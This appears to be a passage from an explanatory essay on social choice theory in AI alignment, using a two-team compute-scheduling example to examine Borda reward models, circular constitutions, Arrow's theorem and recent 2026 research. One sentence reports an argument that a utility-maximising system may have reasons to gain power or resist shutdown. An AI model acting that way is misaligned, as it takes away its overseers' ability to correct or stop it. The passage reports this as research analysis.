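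A Borda score depends on which alternatives are in the sample. Suppose the chips are on time and the leaders choose without noise. Ana ranks "all to Ana" first, the split second and "all to Ben" last, and Ben has the reverse order. Each option wins half its comparisons. Now suppose the developers add a version of the split that wastes an hour, which both leaders like less than the original split. The original split then wins two thirds of its comparisons and comes first, although neither leader has changed their ranking of the three original options. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular risk for language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer.

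### A written constitution

A constitution may rank too few options for the theorem to apply. A ranking that contained only the preferences everybody shares would satisfy unanimity without a dictator. The impossibility results for incomplete rankings don't exclude this, because in the models of Danan and colleagues and of Nakamura, the group can be undecided about probabilities but has a single utility function. A constitution can also leave open how to weigh one team's interests against the other's.

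The system still has to choose a schedule. Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself made by combining people's preferences over principles, and that somebody must use discretion when the principles conflict. The clause suggested at the outset, "share the time fairly unless both teams want otherwise", shows how much can depend on that discretion.

Suppose the system takes "fairly" to mean maximising the teams' total utility, and the rest of the clause to mean following any preference both leaders share. It then ranks R above K, because both leaders do. Suppose there is also a draw with a 75% chance of giving Ana's team everything and a 25% chance of a split. The draw is worth 9 to Ana and 1.5 to Ben, a total of 10.5. The leaders disagree about whether the draw is better than K and whether it is better than R, so the system compares totals in both cases. It ranks K, with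 a total of 12, above the draw, and the draw above R, which has a total of 10. The ranking is therefore circular, with R above K, K above the draw and the draw above R.

None of these comparisons depends on the system's forecast, so a better forecast would not help. Each half of the clause looks reasonable, but together they don't produce a consistent ranking. The drafter could drop the exception for shared preferences, which leads back to a values-only objective. The drafter could instead keep the exception but limit it to joint instructions, or to what the leaders would want after sharing their evidence.

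### A policy agreed among principals

An agreed policy selects R. It keeps unanimity but gives up a fixed utility function, because Critch and Russell's theorem requires the weights on the principals' values to change with events.

A constitution can become such a policy if the stakeholders negotiate its clauses. Ana and Ben might agree to a clause that gives Ana's team priority if the chips arrive on time and Ben's team priority if they arrive late. This clause is rule R, and each leader accepts it because each expects to win, even though it sounds like an impartial rule for allotting time. A drafter should therefore ask why people support any clause that ties someone's share to an event whose probability the stakeholders dispute.

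### How Arrow's theorem differs

People who write about combining preferences for AI often mention Arrow's theorem, which concerns a different obstacle. Around 1950, Kenneth Arrow studied procedures that turn individual rankings of at least three options into a complete and transitive group ranking. Arrow required the procedure to work for any individual rankings, follow every unanimous preference, and rank any two options based only on how the members rank those two. He proved that only a dictatorship meets these conditions.

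Suppose everyone knows that the chips are on time, so no probabilities are involved, and there are three schedules, X, Y and Z. Ana ranks them in the order X, Y, Z, while Ben's order is Y, Z, X and Cara's is Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X, so majority voting doesn't produce a consistent ranking. If we also know how strongly each person prefers one schedule to another, on a common scale, we can get a consistent ranking by adding up their utilities. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers only procedures that use just the order of each person's preferences.

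This remedy doesn't help with the chips, because Ana's and Ben's utilities are already on a common scale and the cluster still fails the test. If Ana and Ben agreed about the chips, Harsanyi's weighted sum would pass the test, but a procedure that used only people's rankings would still face Arrow's theorem. So a drafter who has dealt with one obstacle may still face the other.

Reward models illustrate the difference. Adding the copy of the split that wastes an hour changed how the original split ranked against "all to Ana", which violates Arrow's condition about pairs, even though there was no uncertainty about the chips. Some developers replace the labels for each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to another voting rule, Copeland's, which ranks options by the number of majority contests they win.

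The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a related result from the 1970s, shows that a voting rule must have a dictator if it always selects a single winner, at least three options can win, and nobody can ever gain by misreporting their ranking. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) cites it alongside Arrow's theorem as a limit on rules derived from axioms, and reviews attempts to train neural networks as decision rules instead. In auctions, for example, developers can penalise a network during training according to the most that each bidder could gain by lying. But this requires searching for each bidder's most profitable lie, and the search may miss it, so a network that seems to leave bidders nothing to gain by lying can still fail against a cleverer bidder.

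Training can't remove the obstacle that different probabilities create either. It only affects which of the theorem's conditions a rule violates, and by how much.

### What the 2026 research models

Most recent work on social choice in AI alignment models differences in people's preferences but not in their probability judgments. In Halpern and colleagues' basic model, each person ranks responses to a prompt. In An and Du's overview of machine-learning systems, the inputs are bids, valuations, rankings, approvals, clicks and pairwise comparisons. None of these inputs shows whether two people disagree about facts or about values.

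Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that the public should have a say at each stage of AI development, from whether to build a system to what data and objectives it uses. They mostly describe people's views as preferences over the choices at each stage, but they also mention epistemic voting, which treats votes as evidence about a correct answer. That would suit some of these choices better than others. A single vote on whether to build a system, for example, combines opinions about whether it will make dangerous errors, which are evidence, with opinions about how many errors are acceptable, which are values.

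The most detailed recent results come from Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, published in August. They describe each output by a fixed list of numerical features and assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. The features are the same for everybody, and only the weights differ. For each pair of outputs, they take the difference between the two lists and multiply it by the probability that the AI model picks the first output, minus one half. The average over all the pairs that the model will face is its impact:

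impact = average of (feature difference) × (probability of picking the first output − ½).

A person's gain from the model, compared with choosing at random, is the sum of the entries in this list, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Each person's gain is therefore linear in the impact, and so is the group's total. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the achievable impacts form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Developers can thus use linear optimisation to find the model with the highest total, even if they also require that nobody lose more than a set amount.

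Suppose the only choice is between "all to Ana" and the split when the chips are on time, and the model picks "all to Ana" with probability t. Ana gains 4(t − ½) and Ben gains −6(t − ½). The total is highest at t = 0, where Ana loses 2 and Ben gains 3. The reward model fitted to both leaders' comparisons would instead lead to t = 0.492, almost the same as tossing a coin.

This near-tie is an instance of a general theorem. If training and use involve the same mix of questions, a model fitted to pooled comparisons has the same impact as copying a randomly picked rater's choice on each question. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested their methods on real preferences, including those of 2,387 people who had compared responses from language models. Some of these people did worse than they would have with random choices, both under pooled training and under the model with the highest total. Guaranteeing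 everyone a minimum prevented larger losses but lowered the average gain.

Their framework gives people different utilities but not different probabilities, and it uses one distribution of future questions for everyone. It can still represent a disagreement like Ana and Ben's, even though it assumes that utility is linear in fixed features. The developers could use one feature for each combination of a state and an outcome, equal to 1 if the option gives that outcome in that state and 0 otherwise. Ana's weight for "all to Ana if the chips are on time" would be her probability times her utility, 0.8 × 10 = 8. Each leader's expected utility would then be linear in these features. Adding up the leaders' weights gives the familiar table of scores, which favours R. The framework's total welfare would then be the sum of the leaders' expected utilities, each calculated with that leader's own probabilities.

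If the features instead record each outcome's chance of occurring, the leaders disagree about R's features. Ana thinks R has an 80% chance of giving her team everything, while Ben puts that chance at 20%. Anyone applying the framework to uncertain options therefore has to decide whose probabilities to use, or leave the disagreement hidden in the weights.

Wojtowicz and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to support adding up utilities, but they define unanimity more narrowly, as a condition that applies only if everybody has exactly the same preferences. Ana and Ben agree about R and K but have different preferences overall, so this condition doesn't settle the choice between the two rules.

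### Is expected utility the wrong target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems don't need to maximise expected utility. Like other critics, they reject completeness as a requirement of rationality. They add that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid money pumps by never accepting an option it ranks below one it has already turned down. Exact maximisation is also computationally infeasible for many utility functions.

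Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think that a complete ranking can be harmful. If people have no settled view about how two very different futures compare, a system that ranks those futures anyway may steer people towards one. Maximising a utility function over the whole world may also give a system reasons to gain power or resist being shut down. They prefer systems that work like tools, with consistent aims only within a limited task. They want such systems to follow standards that suit the system's role and that the people affected have negotiated.

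This weakens the case for Harsanyi's second premise, but it doesn't solve the problem of the cluster. A scheduler is already a tool with a limited task, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to be willing to weigh their values against each other within such a task. Ana and Ben do so easily, but they still disagree about the chips. If they negotiate the scheduler's standards, they may agree on rule R for opposite reasons.

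A defender of expected utility can add that any system acting under uncertainty has to trade off risks. Suppose a scheduler has no utility function, only an instruction to switch to the shared machine if the chance of punctual chips is above 60%. At that cutoff, it accepts a 40% chance of late chips for a 60% chance of punctual ones, which makes sense if the loss from late chips is 1.5 times the gain from punctual ones. The teams' own utilities put the loss at 4 and the gain at 3, a ratio of 1.33, which gives the cutoff of 57% found earlier. The designers therefore made a judgment about risk when they chose 60%, whether or not they wrote it down.

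One cutoff isn't a complete expected-utility ranking, since the designers might set another cutoff that implies a different ratio. But if the cutoffs conflict, the system can make a series of choices that leaves both teams worse off. The reply therefore supports checking the trade-offs in a specification against each other, even if the system doesn't have to rank every pair of options.

When applied to the circular constitution, the rule about options already turned down stops the system from going round the circle, but it makes the outcome depend on where the system starts. Starting from K, the system would accept R and then refuse the draw, because it ranks the draw below K. Starting from R, it would accept the draw and then refuse K, because it ranks K below R. The starting point therefore determines whether Ben's team gets an expected value of 8 or 1.5 by his own reckoning. Zhi-Xuan and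 colleagues propose the rule for incomplete rankings rather than circular ones, so this counts against the constitution more than against their proposal.

### What people regard as the best compromise

A designer could also ask which ways of combining values people find acceptable. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, compared the sum of utilities with the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities together and so favours more equal outcomes. They asked adults in the United States to choose the best compromise among three health proposals affecting three groups of equal size. For example, one proposal would cut the average cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for every group. The first has the higher sum, 203 against 153, but the second's product is about thirteen times as large.

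Moore and colleagues used scenarios in which the two methods favoured different proposals, and collected 216 responses under each of four conditions. Participants saw a bar chart whose areas represented the sum, a three-dimensional chart whose volumes represented the product, both charts, or neither.

| Charts shown | Chose the proposal with the highest product | Chose the proposal with the highest sum |
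|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 (76%) | 26 (12%) |
| Volume | 145 (67%) | 38 (18%) |
| Both | 158 (73%) | 24 (11%) |
| None | 116 (54%) | 37 (17%) |

Random choices would have given each method about 72 responses. The preference for the product was strong even among people who saw only the chart that represented the sum. But without charts, participants picked the best proposal only 42% of the time in control scenarios where both methods favoured the same one, so many may have found the bare numbers hard to follow.

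When the methods disagreed, GPT-4, a language model from 2023, favoured the product even more strongly than people did. But in similar control scenarios, where both methods favoured the same proposal, GPT-4 chose that proposal more often than chance only if the prompt described how to calculate the product. Its answers in the other scenarios are therefore weak evidence that it was looking for a fair compromise. Newer models may behave differently.

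The experiments didn't test disagreement about probabilities, because participants knew exactly what each proposal would do for each group. Multiplying utilities instead of adding them doesn't solve the problem such disagreement creates. Moore and colleagues use the product only for utilities of at least 1, so we add 1 to each of Ana's and Ben's utilities. If we multiply the expected utilities that Ana and Ben each calculate from their own probabilities, R gets 9 × 9 = 81 and K gets 7 × 7 = 49, so R wins. If we multiply the utilities of the actual outcomes, R gets 11 × 1 = 11 whether or not the chips are on time, and K still gets 49, so K wins.

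Using the product for outcomes can also conflict with unanimity when everyone agrees about the chances, as the bonus for equality did in the background section. In that example, both leaders preferred a coin toss for all the time to a lottery with a 75% chance of a split and a 25% chance that the time goes unused. The toss always gives a product of 11, while the lottery has an expected product of 0.75 × 49 + 0.25 × 1 = 37. A group that maximised the expected product would choose the lottery against both leaders' wishes. To find out what people think about the cluster, researchers would have to show them R and K with both leaders' probabilities and ask whether the leaders' agreement on R should count.
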